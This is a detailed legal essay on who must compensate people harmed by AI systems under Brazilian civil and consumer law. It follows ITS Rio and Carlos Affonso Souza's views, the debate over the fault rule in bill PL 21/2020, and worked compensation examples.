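# ITS Rio on civil liability for AI harms under Brazilian law

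## What does Brazilian law already say about harm caused by AI?

The Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) is a non-profit association that studies the legal, social and cultural effects of information technology. Columbia Global Centers' *ITS* describes it as an independent think tank. Carlos Affonso Souza is its main voice on who must compensate people harmed by AI systems. According to ITS Rio's *Professores convidados* (2022), he co-founded and directs the institute, holds a doctorate in civil law from the State University of Rio de Janeiro (UERJ) and teaches law there. He is also a partner in a law firm and a columnist for the news portal UOL, according to RioMarket's *Carlos Affonso Souza*, so it matters in which capacity he made a given statement.

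Civil liability is the legal duty to compensate someone for harm, separate from criminal punishment and regulatory fines. In Brazil the rules come mainly from two general statutes, the Civil Code of 2002 and the Consumer Defense Code of 1990. Both apply to companies that build or use AI, although Congress wrote neither with today's AI in mind and has since debated bills with their own liability rules. *Inteligência artificial negocia contratos, mas quem responde pelos erros?*, a legal column in Correio Braziliense (October 2026), gives the usual starting point, which is that an AI system has no legal personality and its decisions do not by themselves release whoever uses it from liability. A victim must therefore sue a person or a company.

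### What the victim has to prove

In a civil liability claim, the victim must show conduct (something the defendant did or failed to do), harm, and causation (the link between the two). Where the law requires it, the victim must also prove fault.

Fault-based liability (*responsabilidade subjetiva*) arises only if the defendant acted negligently or with intent. Under presumed fault, the court treats the defendant as at fault unless the defendant proves otherwise. Strict liability (*responsabilidade objetiva*) requires harm and causation but no proof of fault. Gastaldo (2025), in *Responsabilidade civil por danos causados por sistemas de inteligência artificial*, describes how the law moved from one to the next as machines became faster and more dangerous. Courts began by reading the victim's evidence of fault generously. Later they presumed fault in some cases, and legislators imposed strict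 liability on whole industries, including nuclear power in 1977 and aviation in 1986. The victim of a crash or an explosion knew far less than the manufacturer or operator about what had gone wrong, and often could not prove negligence.

The same gap in knowledge exists with AI. In conventional programming, a person writes out every step, so an expert can in principle find the faulty one. A machine learning system, as Polla (2025) explains in *Inteligência artificial e direito*, instead picks up patterns from data and performs tasks that nobody explicitly programmed it to do. There may therefore be no faulty line to find. Santana and Meirelles (2022), in *A responsabilidade civil envolvendo inteligências artificiais em carros autônomos*, add that such systems can reach results their programmers did not foresee, even though the data people put in still shape the behaviour. This makes it harder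 for a victim to prove negligence, which usually means failing to guard against something foreseeable.

Opacity is a problem even with ordinary software. Gastaldo cites the British Post Office, which bought an accounting program called Horizon from Fujitsu in 1999. When the screen froze during a payment, users pressed enter again, and the program recorded each press as a new payment. The false entries made it look as if branch operators had stolen money, and courts convicted more than 900 of them. The defect came to light only after 16 years. Horizon was a fixed program that an expert could inspect. It is harder to reconstruct what happened with a model that may answer the same question differently on two days, and the defendant usually holds the records that would help.

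It can also be hard to trace an error when several parties are involved. One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third put it into an app, where the user types a badly worded question. The victim normally deals only with the last company. Each of the others can say that the error arose elsewhere, and the victim cannot easily rebut this without inside knowledge.

### The Civil Code

Liability generally requires fault. In the official text from the Câmara dos Deputados (2002), the lower house of Congress, article 186 defines an unlawful act as violating a right and causing harm to another through a voluntary act or omission, negligence or imprudence. The harm may be "exclusively moral", which covers injury to dignity or feelings with no financial loss. Article 927 requires whoever causes harm by an unlawful act to repair it. A company could be liable on this basis if it released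 a medical chatbot without testing it or ignored reports of dangerous answers, but probably not if it tested carefully and the problem was unexpected. The victim has three years to claim civil reparation (article 206).

The sole paragraph of article 927, the risk clause, removes the need to prove fault where a specific statute says so, or where an activity the defendant normally carries on creates, by its nature, a risk to the rights of others. The clause does not list such activities, so judges have to identify them case by case.

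Article 931 is in some ways broader. Subject to other cases in special laws, it makes individual entrepreneurs and companies liable, regardless of fault, for damage from products they put into circulation. The product doesn't have to be defective, and the article isn't restricted to consumers, so a business can invoke it too. But it covers only products, so a court would first have to accept that an AI tool is a product. That is easier to argue for software in a machine than for answers that a company sells over the internet.

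If several parties contributed to the harm and are jointly liable, the victim can claim the whole sum from any one of them, and they settle their shares among themselves. Under article 265, a court may not presume joint liability; it must come from a statute or an agreement. Article 942 imposes it when an offence has more than one author. The victim must still show that each defendant is an author of the offence, which for AI again raises the problem of the long chain.

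Compensation is based on the extent of the harm, but under article 944 a judge may reduce it if the harm is excessively disproportionate to the gravity of the fault. Article 945 lowers it if the victim's own fault contributed to the harm.

If the operator is a public body, a separate rule in Article 37 of the Constitution makes the state strictly liable for harm that its agents cause. Gastaldo applies this rule to police who arrest the wrong person because of a false facial recognition match, and argues that a state which adopts such a system takes on the risk of its errors. Gastaldo supports this with case law on wrongful arrest, including three decisions of the São Paulo appeal court between January and April 2024. Those cases concern mistaken arrests, not AI as such, so applying them to facial recognition is Gastaldo's own inference, though a small one.

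### The Consumer Defense Code

People who can use the Consumer Defense Code are in a much better position, because its definitions are broad. Article 2 defines a consumer as any person or company that acquires or uses a product or service "as final recipient" (Senado Federal, *Código de Defesa do Consumidor e normas correlatas*, 2023). Under article 3, suppliers include foreign companies, and a service is any activity supplied in the consumer market for remuneration. A product may be intangible, which leaves room for software.

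Article 12 makes the manufacturer, producer, builder and importer strictly liable for harm from defective products, and article 14 does the same for service suppliers. Both articles also cover insufficient or inadequate information about use and risks. So a company may be liable for harm from a tool that works properly if the company failed to explain what the tool could not safely do.

A product is legally defective when it does not offer the safety that people may legitimately expect of it. The court considers its presentation, its reasonably expected uses and risks, and when the supplier put it into circulation. The test for services is almost the same. A product does not become defective because a better one reaches the market. Nor does a service become defective because the supplier has adopted new techniques, so a patient could not win a claim merely by showing that a clinic had replaced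 a person with a machine.

The supplier has few defences and must prove them. A manufacturer escapes liability only by showing that it did not put the product on the market, that the product has no defect, or that the consumer or a third party is exclusively at fault. A service supplier can rely on the last two defences. Once the victim has shown harm and its cause, the supplier must therefore prove that the AI tool was safe enough. For other facts, including causation, article 6, VIII gives the judge discretion to reverse the burden of proof if the consumer's allegation is plausible or the consumer is at a disadvantage (*hipossuficiente*). A user who has no access to the model or its records seems a good candidate for this reversal.

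Article 14, paragraph 4 makes an exception to strict liability that matters in medicine and law, because the personal liability of independent professionals depends on fault. A self-employed doctor who follows an AI system's wrong diagnosis is liable only if relying on it was negligent. Gastaldo notes that using such a system does not in itself change which liability rule applies, and that the doctor or hospital can often seek compensation from the company that sold it.

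Article 17 extends the protection to all victims of the event, whether or not they bought anything. In Gastaldo's example of self-driving cars, the passenger would claim under article 12 and the pedestrian under article 12 by way of article 17.

Joint liability is also easier to establish under the Consumer Defense Code than under the Civil Code. Articles 7 and 25 impose it on everyone responsible for the harm. Under Article 25, paragraph 2, if a component of a product or service causes the harm, its manufacturer and the company that incorporated it are both liable. Companies now build AI products by putting one firm's model inside another firm's app, so both firms could be liable for harm caused by the model if a court accepts the model as a component. Article 25 also bans contract terms that exclude or reduce the duty to compensate, so a disclaimer in the terms of use cannot remove that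 duty.

### Where the law is unsettled

The wording leaves at least three things open, and they matter more for AI than for most other products.

One question is whether an output that nobody could have foreseen counts as a defect. A consumer would argue that the test is the safety people may expect, not what the engineers could predict, so an app that offers advice on doses should not recommend a dangerous one, whatever the reason. A supplier would reply that reasonable expectations include known risks, that chatbots are widely known to make mistakes, and that the app displayed a warning. Santana and Meirelles conclude that "defect", "product" and "service" all need reinterpretation, with consequences for the defences and for theories of causation. Polla finds that existing civil liability law is adequate without a new regime, as long as courts interpret it for the new context. Both views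 leave the interpretation to judges. The consumer's argument looks stronger where the company marketed the tool for the task that went wrong, and weaker where the user used a general chatbot in a way its supplier had warned against.

A related dispute is whether manufacturers are liable for risks that were unknown when the product went on sale. Under Article 12, a manufacturer escapes liability only by proving one of three defences, and that the risk could not have been known is not one of them. But the time of circulation is one of the circumstances that define a defect, so a manufacturer can argue that if nobody knew of the danger then, nobody could expect protection against it, and the product was not defective. Against this, the date may refer to the safety standards people expected at the time, not to what science had discovered. Where legislators wanted knowledge to count, they said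 so, as in Article 10, which bans products that the supplier "knows or should know" to be highly dangerous. That makes the consumer's reading somewhat more convincing, though the wording does not settle the dispute.

Much may depend on whether an AI tool is a product or a service. For a product, the relevant date is when it entered circulation, which is hard to determine for a model that its developer keeps updating. For a service, it is when the supplier provided it, and an online tool arguably provides its service afresh with each answer. On that view, a company that learned of a problem in March could hardly claim it was unknown when the tool gave an answer in June. Article 10 separately requires suppliers who discover a danger after launch to tell the authorities and consumers immediately.

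It is also unclear whether using AI is enough on its own to bring a company under the risk clause. Gastaldo sees no difficulty in applying the clause to self-driving cars. Polla points out that an injury from an autonomous vehicle probably cannot be treated like one from a voice assistant that answers questions, because the risks differ. This seems right, because the clause concerns the defendant's activity and not the tool. With or without AI, driving in traffic is dangerous and drafting letters is not. The hard cases lie in between, such as an AI system that screens loan applicants or answers questions about health. One could argue that errors are a regular and measurable result of running such a system for millions of people, so whoever profits from it should bear their cost. But almost any activity on that scale harms someone, and if that were enough, the fault rule would rarely apply.

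### A worked example

Suppose a pharmacy offers a symptom app that it built on a model licensed from a developer. The app recommends a harmful dose. A customer buys the medicine through the app, takes the dose and loses R$40,000 in hospital bills and earnings. A court finds the service defective and treats the model as a component. It attributes 70% of the harm to the pharmacy, which had switched off a dosage check, and 30% to the developer.

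The customer can sue the pharmacy, the developer or both without having to prove that anyone was careless. They can demand the full R$40,000 from either, but can't collect more than that in total. The percentages matter only afterwards, when article 13 lets whoever paid recover money from the others according to their part in causing the harm.

| The customer collects | Payment between the companies | Final cost to the pharmacy | Final cost to the developer |
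|---|---|---|---|
| R$40,000 from the pharmacy | Developer pays pharmacy R$12,000 | R$28,000 | R$12,000 |
| R$40,000 from the developer | Pharmacy pays developer R$28,000 | R$28,000 | R$12,000 |
| R$20,000 from each | Pharmacy pays developer R$8,000 | R$28,000 | R$12,000 |

Joint liability moves the risk of insolvency from the victim to the companies. If the developer is bankrupt, the customer still collects R$40,000 from the pharmacy, which may never recover the developer's R$12,000 share. The result is harsher if the pharmacy is bankrupt, because the developer can end up paying everything despite having only 30% of the responsibility. If the customer had given the medicine to a child, the child could claim as well, under article 17.

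The pharmacy could try to show that the customer alone was at fault, for example because the customer entered a false body weight. It would be unlikely to escape liability by calling the developer a third party, since article 25 makes the two jointly liable for the component.

In another example, a laboratory that makes supplements for resale uses a similar tool to calculate doses. The tool makes the same kind of error, and the laboratory has to destroy a batch worth R$40,000. A company counts as a consumer only if it is the final recipient, and this one used the tool as an input to its own production, so in this example a court refuses to apply the Consumer Defense Code.

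Under the general rule, the laboratory must prove that the tool's supplier, the model's developer or both were negligent. It cannot ask the court to reverse the burden of proof under article 6, VIII, and article 25 does not protect it against contract terms that limit liability. If it cannot prove negligence, it recovers nothing unless it can avoid the fault requirement through article 931, if the court sees the tool as a product, or through the risk clause, if the court sees the supplier's activity as inherently risky.

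If the claimant proves that both companies were at fault, article 942 of the Civil Code makes them jointly liable. The claimant can then collect the full R$40,000 from either company, less any reduction for its own failure to check the doses. The companies divide the amount between themselves under article 283, which presumes equal shares. Each would bear R$20,000 of the full amount unless one proved that a different division, such as 70 to 30, was correct.

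## Who should answer, according to Carlos Affonso Souza and his ITS Rio colleagues?

In early 2017, the European Parliament suggested giving some robots legal personality, which Brazilian law denies them. Brazilian lawyers took up the idea, including Souza in 2018. He then turned to Brazil's existing rules, and later to the people behind the machine.

### Should the robot pay?

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and owe debts in one's own name. The law gives it to people, companies, associations and foundations. The European Parliament's resolution recommended considering a version of it, sometimes called "electronic personality", for autonomous, intelligent robots.

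Souza examined the proposal with three other lawyers in *Considerações iniciais sobre inteligência artificial, ética e autonomia pessoal* (Doneda, Mendes and colleagues, 2018). The journal lists Souza as a director of ITS Rio and a professor at UERJ, and co-author Norberto Nuno Gomes de Andrade as a privacy and public policy specialist at Facebook. All four signed the article, so it presents their joint views.

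Souza and his colleagues found that liability was a major concern in the study behind the resolution. With electronic personality, the victim would not have to work out whether the manufacturer, programmer or operator was responsible, because the robot itself would owe the compensation.

A robot with legal personality can pay only out of assets that someone has given it. Doneda and colleagues compare this to a foundation, which exists because someone has set property aside. Suppose a delivery robot has a fund of R$10,000 and causes R$40,000 of harm. If the robot alone is liable, the victim collects R$10,000 and bears the other R$30,000, while the manufacturer and the operator lose no more than they put into the fund. If those companies remain liable alongside the robot, the victim can still recover everything, but personality has only added a defendant with R$10,000. A law could require a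 fund large enough for any likely accident, but that would be close to compulsory insurance.

The four authors suggest going directly to insurance. They doubt that legal personality for robots is the only way to deal with harm robots cause, or even the best. They ask who would manage a robot's assets and whether broad insurance would protect victims more efficiently. They point out that the resolution itself mentions both a compulsory register of robots and insurance.

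In discussing robots, they do not settle who would have to buy the policy or whether victims would have to prove fault. Ordinary liability insurance pays only when the insured person is liable, so legislators or courts would still have to choose between strict and fault-based liability. A fund that paid every victim regardless of fault would avoid that choice but cost more.

Souza and his colleagues call legal personality for robots a serious prospect, and object mainly to deciding the question on compensation alone. Unlike a foundation, which is a legal person without a body, a robot may look human and keep an elderly person company. Following the legal scholar Ryan Calo, they expect people to respond to such machines differently from other objects. They also note that France and Portugal now treat animals as sentient beings rather than things, and ask whether similar reasoning could apply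 to robots. Jack Balkin, another scholar they cite, is more sceptical. He thinks people let a machine replace a human only for particular functions, such as driving a car or booking a haircut.

Calo's choice of words also matters for liability. Calo calls robot behaviour that the programmers had not imagined "emergent" rather than "autonomous", because machines did not yet act with complete autonomy. If a robot really decided for itself, its maker could argue that the robot was responsible for the harm. That argument is much weaker if the robot only reacted to its surroundings in a way nobody had predicted, since somebody still designed it, trained it and put it there.

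### The rules Brazil already had

Souza presented *Inteligência Artificial & Regulação* to the Chamber of Deputies on 16 October 2018. The slides give his ITS Rio email address, which suggests that he was speaking for the institute. In them he claimed that Brazilian law already contains important elements on liability and data protection, a claim that has become central to his position.

He divided the liability rules into two groups. The general rules are in the Consumer Defense Code and the Civil Code. The specific rules are in the Marco Civil da Internet, a 2014 law on internet use, and the 2018 general data protection law (LGPD).

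He quoted article 19 of the Marco Civil. As it then stood, an internet platform was liable for third-party content only if it disobeyed a specific court order to take the content down. This rule does not fit AI well, because a company whose own chatbot writes something defamatory has no third party to point to, as a social network does when a user writes a defamatory post, unless a court treats the person who typed the prompt as the author.

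The data protection law may help victims more. Souza noted that it mostly affects how companies build their databases, but that it can also affect how algorithms operate, for instance through human review or what people call a "right to explanation". A person who learns why a system rejected them has evidence for a lawsuit, although the right does not itself make anyone liable. Souza also asked whether consumer law requires companies to tell people that they are not talking to a human on an automated call.

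Souza claimed only that existing law offers important elements, which fall short of a complete regime, and he did not present them as a reason to leave AI unregulated. He told the deputies that regulation could steer AI towards a positive social impact, provided that a discussion of ethics accompanied it. In his overview of foreign strategies, he listed a liability regime that balances innovation and protection, but he did not specify in the slides which regime would do so. His reference to the two codes does not settle this either, because the Consumer Defense Code relies mainly on strict liability and the Civil Code mainly on fault. Endorsing both leaves open which rule should govern when it is unclear which code applies.

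### The man inside the chess machine

Souza also contributed to *Inteligência artificial e direito* (2019), a collection of essays edited by Ana Frazão and Caitlin Mulholland. The second edition includes a chapter by Souza and Jordan Vinícius de Oliveira whose title means "On the shoulders of robots?". The chapter discusses how attitudes to AI swing between fascination and disillusion in fields from health and policing to transport and sex, and its last part turns to the history of technology for a more balanced view. None of its headings concerns liability.

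In a 2020 chapter, Souza and Vinicius Padrão apply this suspicion of hype to the question of who should pay. Its title translates as "Civil liability and the 'new Turks': the role of human conduct in harm related to artificial intelligence", and it appeared in *O Direito Civil na era da inteligência artificial*, edited by Tepedino and Silva.

The Turk was an eighteenth-century automaton in oriental costume that amazed the courts of Europe by playing chess. A person hidden in the table under the board made the moves. The exposure of the trick in 1820 disappointed people who had seen a promising technological future in the machine, as Ribeiro (2022) recounts in a dissertation that draws on the chapter. Souza and Padrão think many people today are similarly fascinated by AI and see it as something straight from the cinema. They say this fascination can "obscure the correct treatment of the technology"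 at its present stage of development.

A lawyer who pictures AI as a film robot will ask whether the machine is a person and whether it could pay, while one who pictures the Turk will look for whoever chose the data, decided that the system was ready or used it for a job it could not do. Souza and Padrão's headings cover the unpredictability of AI errors, new vulnerabilities from digitalisation, and the human factor in discrimination by AI.

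The image has limits because nobody chooses each answer of a system that has learned from data, as the hidden player chose each move. People contribute earlier, through design, testing and deployment, so their contribution is harder to connect with a particular injury. Ribeiro agrees that fantasy has distorted the legal debate but warns that lawyers who consider only the technology of their day risk producing law that is soon out of date. This warning carries more weight now than it did in 2020 because AI systems have become far more capable.

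The title suggests that the people whose conduct lies behind the system should answer. That is compatible with both fault-based liability, which rests on a judgment about conduct, and strict liability, which also falls on people and companies. Souza and Padrão express no preference between the two in the headings or in the passages that Ribeiro quotes, so the chapter is not evidence for either rule.

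Self-driving cars show why the human role needs closer definition. *Interação ser humano-máquina* (2022), an article in the law journal of the University of São Paulo, discusses a standard of "meaningful human control" and how it affects liability for accidents involving such cars. If a car gave the person in the driver's seat two seconds to react, the conduct that mattered was probably that of the company that designed the handover, even though the person is easy to find and blame.

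### Writers who did choose

Eduardo Magrani, Priscilla Silva and Rafael Viola took a clearer position in the 2019 collection than Souza did in his 2018 slides, because they named a liability rule and gave a reason for it. In the passage that Ribeiro quotes, they ask which system of civil liability protects people and their property most effectively. They consider strict liability more suitable and better able to protect the victim because activities involving AI are so complex. This is their own view, not the institute's position.

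Grounds other than complexity are possible. Ribeiro also cites Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who defended strict liability for the owners or users of AI on economic grounds in 2011. If owners have to pay for all the harm their systems cause, they have a reason to use AI only where its benefits exceed its costs to society. In the 2019 collection, Mulholland draws on social solidarity to suggest making the businesses that develop or exploit AI bear even the risks that nobody could have known about.

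ITS Rio's website also carries a paper by a lawyer, Albiani (2019), in *Responsabilidade Civil e Inteligência artificial*. Albiani mentions no affiliation with the institute, so the paper is evidence of what ITS Rio circulated, not of what it thinks. It is nevertheless more specific than Souza's slides about who pays under existing law:

- The business that produces the AI and profits from it is strictly liable, because whoever takes the benefit of an activity should bear its risks.
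- An independent programmer is liable only for fault, which means that the victim must show a programming error or that the harmful behaviour was foreseeable. If the programmer works for a company, the company is strictly liable and there is no need to examine the programmer's fault.
- Between private individuals, fault is the general rule. If neither was careless, the victim receives nothing.

Albiani thinks strict liability could go too far. A business that cannot predict what its system will do cannot prevent the harm either, and it may decide that the risk outweighs the profit and stop investing. Many systems also need practical use to improve, so requiring perfect safety before launch could keep them off the market. Albiani also reports both sides of the dispute over liability for risks that were unknown when a product went on sale, and observes that leaving such harm uncompensated would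 be hard to reconcile with a code that deliberately removed the need to prove fault.

Albiani differs most clearly from Souza on autonomy. Albiani argues that the more autonomous a robot becomes, the less the law should treat it as a tool of its maker or owner, and that traditional solutions will eventually stop fitting. Albiani therefore wants a separate liability system that considers each party's part in causing the harm, the type of technology, its autonomy and the state of scientific knowledge. Souza and Padrão focus on the human conduct that talk of autonomy can hide. The difference matters little to victims today, because neither approach makes the machine itself pay. It becomes important if legislators have to decide whether greater autonomy should reduce a developer's responsibility, because Souza's emphasis on the people behind the system is a reason not to reduce it.

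### Can the victim prove the claim?

The strongest objection to relying on existing law is that a victim may have several possible defendants but be unable to prove a case against any of them. For Ribeiro, the difficulty is causation. The Civil Code requires a direct and immediate link between conduct and harm. Machine learning weakens the link between the programmer's original actions and the system's later behavior, and strict liability does not remove this problem.

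Some of the best evidence for the objection is in the article Souza co-wrote. Doneda and colleagues describe a successful Black American businessman whose credit card company cut his limit from $10,800 to $3,800. According to the company's letter, he had recently shopped at many stores whose other customers had poor credit histories. The company had not used race directly, but the choice of stores probably served as a proxy for race. Without the letter's explanation, he would have known only that his limit had fallen.

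A German example from the same article shows how arbitrary such a reason can be. The credit agency SCHUFA penalized consumers who had asked to see their own data, because people who did so had defaulted more often, though nobody claimed that asking caused the defaults. Germany banned the practice in 2009 after heavy criticism. The four authors point out that one has to know an algorithm's inputs or its statistical method to find out whether it discriminates, and that business secrecy often protects both.

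It is also harder to define a defect in cases like these. A credit model may be statistically sound and still treat a person unfairly, for example by giving a well-paid worker in a poor district the same score as the neighbours. The lender can say that the model works as intended. The consumer could reply that people may legitimately expect not to be judged by their address, but would first need to discover that the address was decisive.

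For physical injuries, the Consumer Defense Code answers much of the objection because it requires the supplier to disprove the defect. Albiani also mentions that, under strict liability based on risk, an unavoidable event releases the defendant only if it comes from outside the business. A lightning strike that destroys a hospital's equipment would normally count as external, but an unexpected answer from a medical chatbot seems internal because the company sells answers. A court that accepted this would not excuse the company merely because its engineers did not expect the answer.

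Causation is harder, partly because it involves two problems. The first is identifying which company's work made the system go wrong, though joint liability under the Consumer Defense Code largely relieves the victim of that task. The second is showing that the system's output caused the loss. A patient who took a dose recommended by an app may have kept a screenshot and a medical report. A rejected borrower has to show that a fair assessment would have led to a loan, and the lender holds the records needed to show it. A judge may reverse the burden of proof, but the borrower must first know enough to bring a claim.

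People whom consumer law doesn't protect have the weakest position. A business like the supplements laboratory may have to prove negligence as well as causation. If a private individual's AI system harms another individual, there may be no business to sue. Albiani also raises the case of free software that people around the world can adapt and improve. Someone who follows Souza and Padrão's advice to look for the human behind the machine may then find hundreds of people, none of whom made a decisive mistake.

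The modest form of Souza's claim holds despite the objection, since the two codes do contain important elements. They help a consumer with a visible injury and a known supplier much more than someone whom an opaque system has refused credit or a job. Strict liability alone would not solve the latter's problem, because it only removes the need to prove fault, and these victims lack proof of what the system did. Access to records and a reliable reversal of the burden of proof could help them more than a change in the liability rule. The data protection half of Souza's 2018 claim therefore matters more to liability than it first appears, because a right to an explanation is one of the few ways to obtain evidence before going to court.

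## Why was the fault rule in PL 21/2020 contested?

Souza told the Chamber of Deputies in October 2018 that Brazilian law already contained important elements on liability. Less than three years later, the Chamber passed a bill that made fault-based liability the default for AI.

Deputy Eduardo Bismarck introduced PL 21/2020 on 4 February 2020. Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto (2022), in *O marco regulatório da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, compare his text with the one the Chamber approved. Under Bismarck's version, those who developed and operated AI were responsible for its decisions as the law provided and according to their functions, which left the choice between fault and strict liability open. The rapporteur, Luisa Canziani, wrote a substitute that chose fault-based liability, and the Chamber approved it under an urgent procedure on 29 September 2021. The Chamber took 19 months,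 while Congress had spent eight years on the data protection law and seven on the Marco Civil. According to Digital Policy Alert, the bill was introduced in the Senate on 3 February 2022 and rejected on 10 December 2024, when the Senate passed PL 2338/2023 instead.

### What article 6 required

The disputed passage is article 6, VI, in Câmara dos Deputados' *Estabelece fundamentos, princípios e diretrizes para o desenvolvimento e a aplicação* (2023), a copy of the text that left the Chamber in September 2021. Article 6 lists guidelines for public authorities that regulate AI. Item VI requires rules on the liability of AI agents (the people and companies in the chain of development and operation) to be fault-based "unless the law provides otherwise". The rules must also consider each agent's actual participation, the specific harm to prevent or repair, and how agents can show compliance through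 reasonable efforts that match international standards and best market practice.

The fault guideline was addressed to those who write rules, so it would not have decided a lawsuit by itself. Article 8 left sector bodies to apply the guidelines and set "rights, duties and responsibilities" under federal regulation. A health regulator drafting rules on diagnostic software would therefore have had to start from fault-based liability, but Congress could have departed from the guideline in any later statute.

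The exception for other laws preserved the strict liability rules in the Consumer Defense Code and article 931 of the Civil Code. It also preserved the risk clause, but less securely, because a defendant could have argued that Congress had decided AI in general is not risky by nature when it chose a fault rule.

The reference to market practice mattered because article 4 let codes of conduct and good-practice guides serve as signs of compliance, so companies could have helped write the standard by which a court judged their care. Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto also object that an agent's actual participation is hard to measure in a complex system.

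Two paragraphs of article 6 set rules for particular victims. Paragraph 4 repeated the constitutional rule on state liability, which also covers private companies providing public services. Paragraph 3 made AI agents liable to consumers regardless of fault, but only "within the limit of" their actual participation in the harmful event, "observing" the Consumer Defense Code.

### R$40,000 or R$28,000?

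Paragraph 3 could have left the customer harmed by the pharmacy's app with less compensation. Under existing law, the customer can collect the full R$40,000 from the pharmacy, although it bears only 70% of the responsibility. If "limit" meant a cap on what each company owed the consumer, the pharmacy would have owed R$28,000 and the developer R$12,000. The customer would then have been unable to recover R$12,000 if the developer were bankrupt, or R$28,000 if the pharmacy were.

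The lower figure fits the limiting phrase better. The Consumer Defense Code already divides the cost among the companies according to their part in the harm, so a limit on only this later division would have added nothing. But a court could hardly "observe" the code while ignoring its rule of joint liability, and article 4 listed harmony with the code as one of the bill's foundations. A judge could also have read the limit as excluding only companies that had played no part in the harm. The customer therefore had a good argument for R$40,000, but would have had to win a dispute that does not arise under existing law.

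Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto treat the consumer paragraph as a harmless repetition of the code and do not discuss the limit. Their reading seems too generous, because having to sue every company for its share could harm consumers more than the fault rule, from which they were exempt anyway.

The supplements laboratory, which consumer law does not protect in the example, would have had to prove its loss, the causal link and fault. It might have shown, for instance, that the developer had skipped dosage tests that were standard in the industry. The developer could have answered that it had followed a recognised code of conduct. The Civil Code's fault rule already applies to the laboratory, so the bill's main threat was to its other options. The risk clause would have been harder to use, and rules built on "actual participation" might have replaced joint liability with a system that made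 each party liable only for its share. With the same 70–30 split, a laboratory that could prove negligence only against the developer might then have recovered R$12,000.

### The open letter

Specialists responded with an open letter to the Senate, which the legal news site Consultor Jurídico reported on 27 October 2021. According to Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto, the letter warned of "generalised" freedom from responsibility. They share the concern because victims know much less about AI systems than companies do. They do not name the signatories, so their account does not show whether Souza or anyone else from ITS Rio signed.

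The letter proposed new wording for item VI, identical to an amendment by deputy Bohn Gass that the Chamber had rejected. Under this wording, those applying the law would have chosen the liability rule case by case, based on the type of AI, its risk, its degree of autonomy from humans and the nature of the agents involved. A film recommender and a self-driving car could then have fallen under different rules.

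This was a smaller demand than strict liability for all AI. It removed the preference for fault without replacing it with another, so companies and victims had little guidance before a dispute. It also did not settle whether greater autonomy should increase or reduce a developer's liability, the question on which Albiani's approach differs from that of Souza and Padrão.

### The liability panel of May 2022

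The Senate set up the Commission of Jurists to draft a replacement for PL 21/2020 and two other AI bills. On 13 May 2022 the commission held a panel on civil liability, where all four speakers opposed the fault rule. Danilo Doneda, one of Souza's co-authors from 2018, moderated the panel with the lawyer Filipe Medon. The transcript is in Senado Federal's *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022).

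Anderson Schreiber of UERJ called a legal preference for one type of liability pointless, because a later statute would still have to specify it. He said that if Brazilian law had a preference, it would be for strict liability in activities of more than ordinary risk. He also rejected a single regime for AI, whether fault-based or strict, arguing that AI is an instrument and that nobody would put every use of medical techniques under one liability rule. He cited the Consumer Defense Code's exception for independent professionals as a model.

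Caitlin Mulholland of the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro objected that the bill would make victims prove negligence in an opaque system. She favoured the risk clause as the general basis for liability, with fault-based liability in some cases and possibly compulsory insurance.

Nelson Rosenvald, of the Brazilian Institute of Civil Liability Studies, considered even the term "fault-based liability" unclear. Some scholars base fault mainly on carelessness and others on the breach of a legal duty, and the bill did not specify whether a court could presume fault. He preferred to borrow from existing rules. For example, an employer is strictly liable for harm an employee causes at work, so a hospital that delegates a task to a surgical robot could be liable in the same way.

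Gisela Sampaio, who teaches at UERJ and practises at the law firm BMA, compared a fully self-driving car with an app that recommends medical treatment. The car's manufacturer would probably be strictly liable, and so might its owner, because the Superior Court of Justice already holds vehicle owners liable for the careless driving of people who borrow their cars. A doctor who followed the app would be liable only if at fault. Sampaio said it would be "absurd" to put the owner and the doctor under one rule, but she would choose strict liability if developers and suppliers had to have a single rule.

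Doneda then asked whether the bill should deal with civil liability at all. "No way," Schreiber answered, because rules detailed enough to be useful would dominate the bill. Mulholland called including liability harmful, and Sampaio called it reckless. They argued that the existing codes could handle most cases and that Brazil was not ready to copy Europe's risk categories.

Some of their own remarks count against relying on existing law alone. Mulholland acknowledged that courts had rarely applied the risk clause, which is the main hope of a victim like the laboratory. Rosenvald foresaw suppliers arguing that a machine that caused harm while working perfectly had no defect. He proposed defining defects through design duties, such as an emergency shutdown and updates for as long as the product stays on the market, but somebody would have to write those duties down. When Clara Iglesias Keller,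 a member of the Commission, asked how victims could prove harm from opaque systems, Mulholland replied that proving causation would be harder still and admitted that her answer was very abstract.

The panel's unanimity also calls for some caution. Sampaio said that twenty liability scholars would have agreed as readily as four, but acknowledged that a specialist in a particular sector might not. No company or trade association spoke on the panel. In her review of the hearings on 18 May, the rapporteur Laura Schertel Mendes reported firm criticism of the fault rule, but listed the need for any special regime as still under debate (Senado Federal, *Ata da 6ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022). Later that month, Fernandes (2022) responded to the panel in *Nem subjetiva, nem objetiva*, calling the choice between fault and strict liability a mistaken dichotomy.

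### Would strict liability deter innovation?

Some in industry defended the fault rule. ABO2O (2022), an association of online marketplaces, digital banks and other platforms, sent the Commission a technical note on 10 June. The association preferred fault to strict liability, but argued that item VI was too broad because it ignored differences between technologies and stages of development.

ABO2O first argues that strict liability at the development stage would endanger innovation and trade secrets. In its view, a developer that has met its duties of information and safety should face no further liability for that stage, and the liability regime should apply only once the system is in operation. However, a model rarely injures the public before somebody uses it, and the cause may still lie in its design. If the pharmacy's app recommends a harmful dose partly because of how the developer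 trained the model, the harm occurs in operation but 30% of the responsibility belongs to development. Releasing the developer would leave the pharmacy or the customer to bear the developer's R$12,000 share. Protection for tests in a closed environment would be easier to defend. ABO2O also asks for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision.

The association's second argument is that companies will invest less in safety if they must pay however careful they are. An invented example shows the flaw in this argument. Suppose a tool causes ten accidents a year, each costing R$40,000, and a safety check for R$100,000 would prevent six of them. Under strict liability, the company pays R$400,000 without the check and R$260,000 with it, including the check itself, so it has a good reason to be careful. Under the fault rule, it also has a reason if every victim can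 prove that it skipped the check. But if only two can, it pays R$80,000 in compensation, which is less than the price of the check. The incentive that ABO2O relies on therefore weakens as AI becomes harder to inspect, because fewer victims can prove fault.

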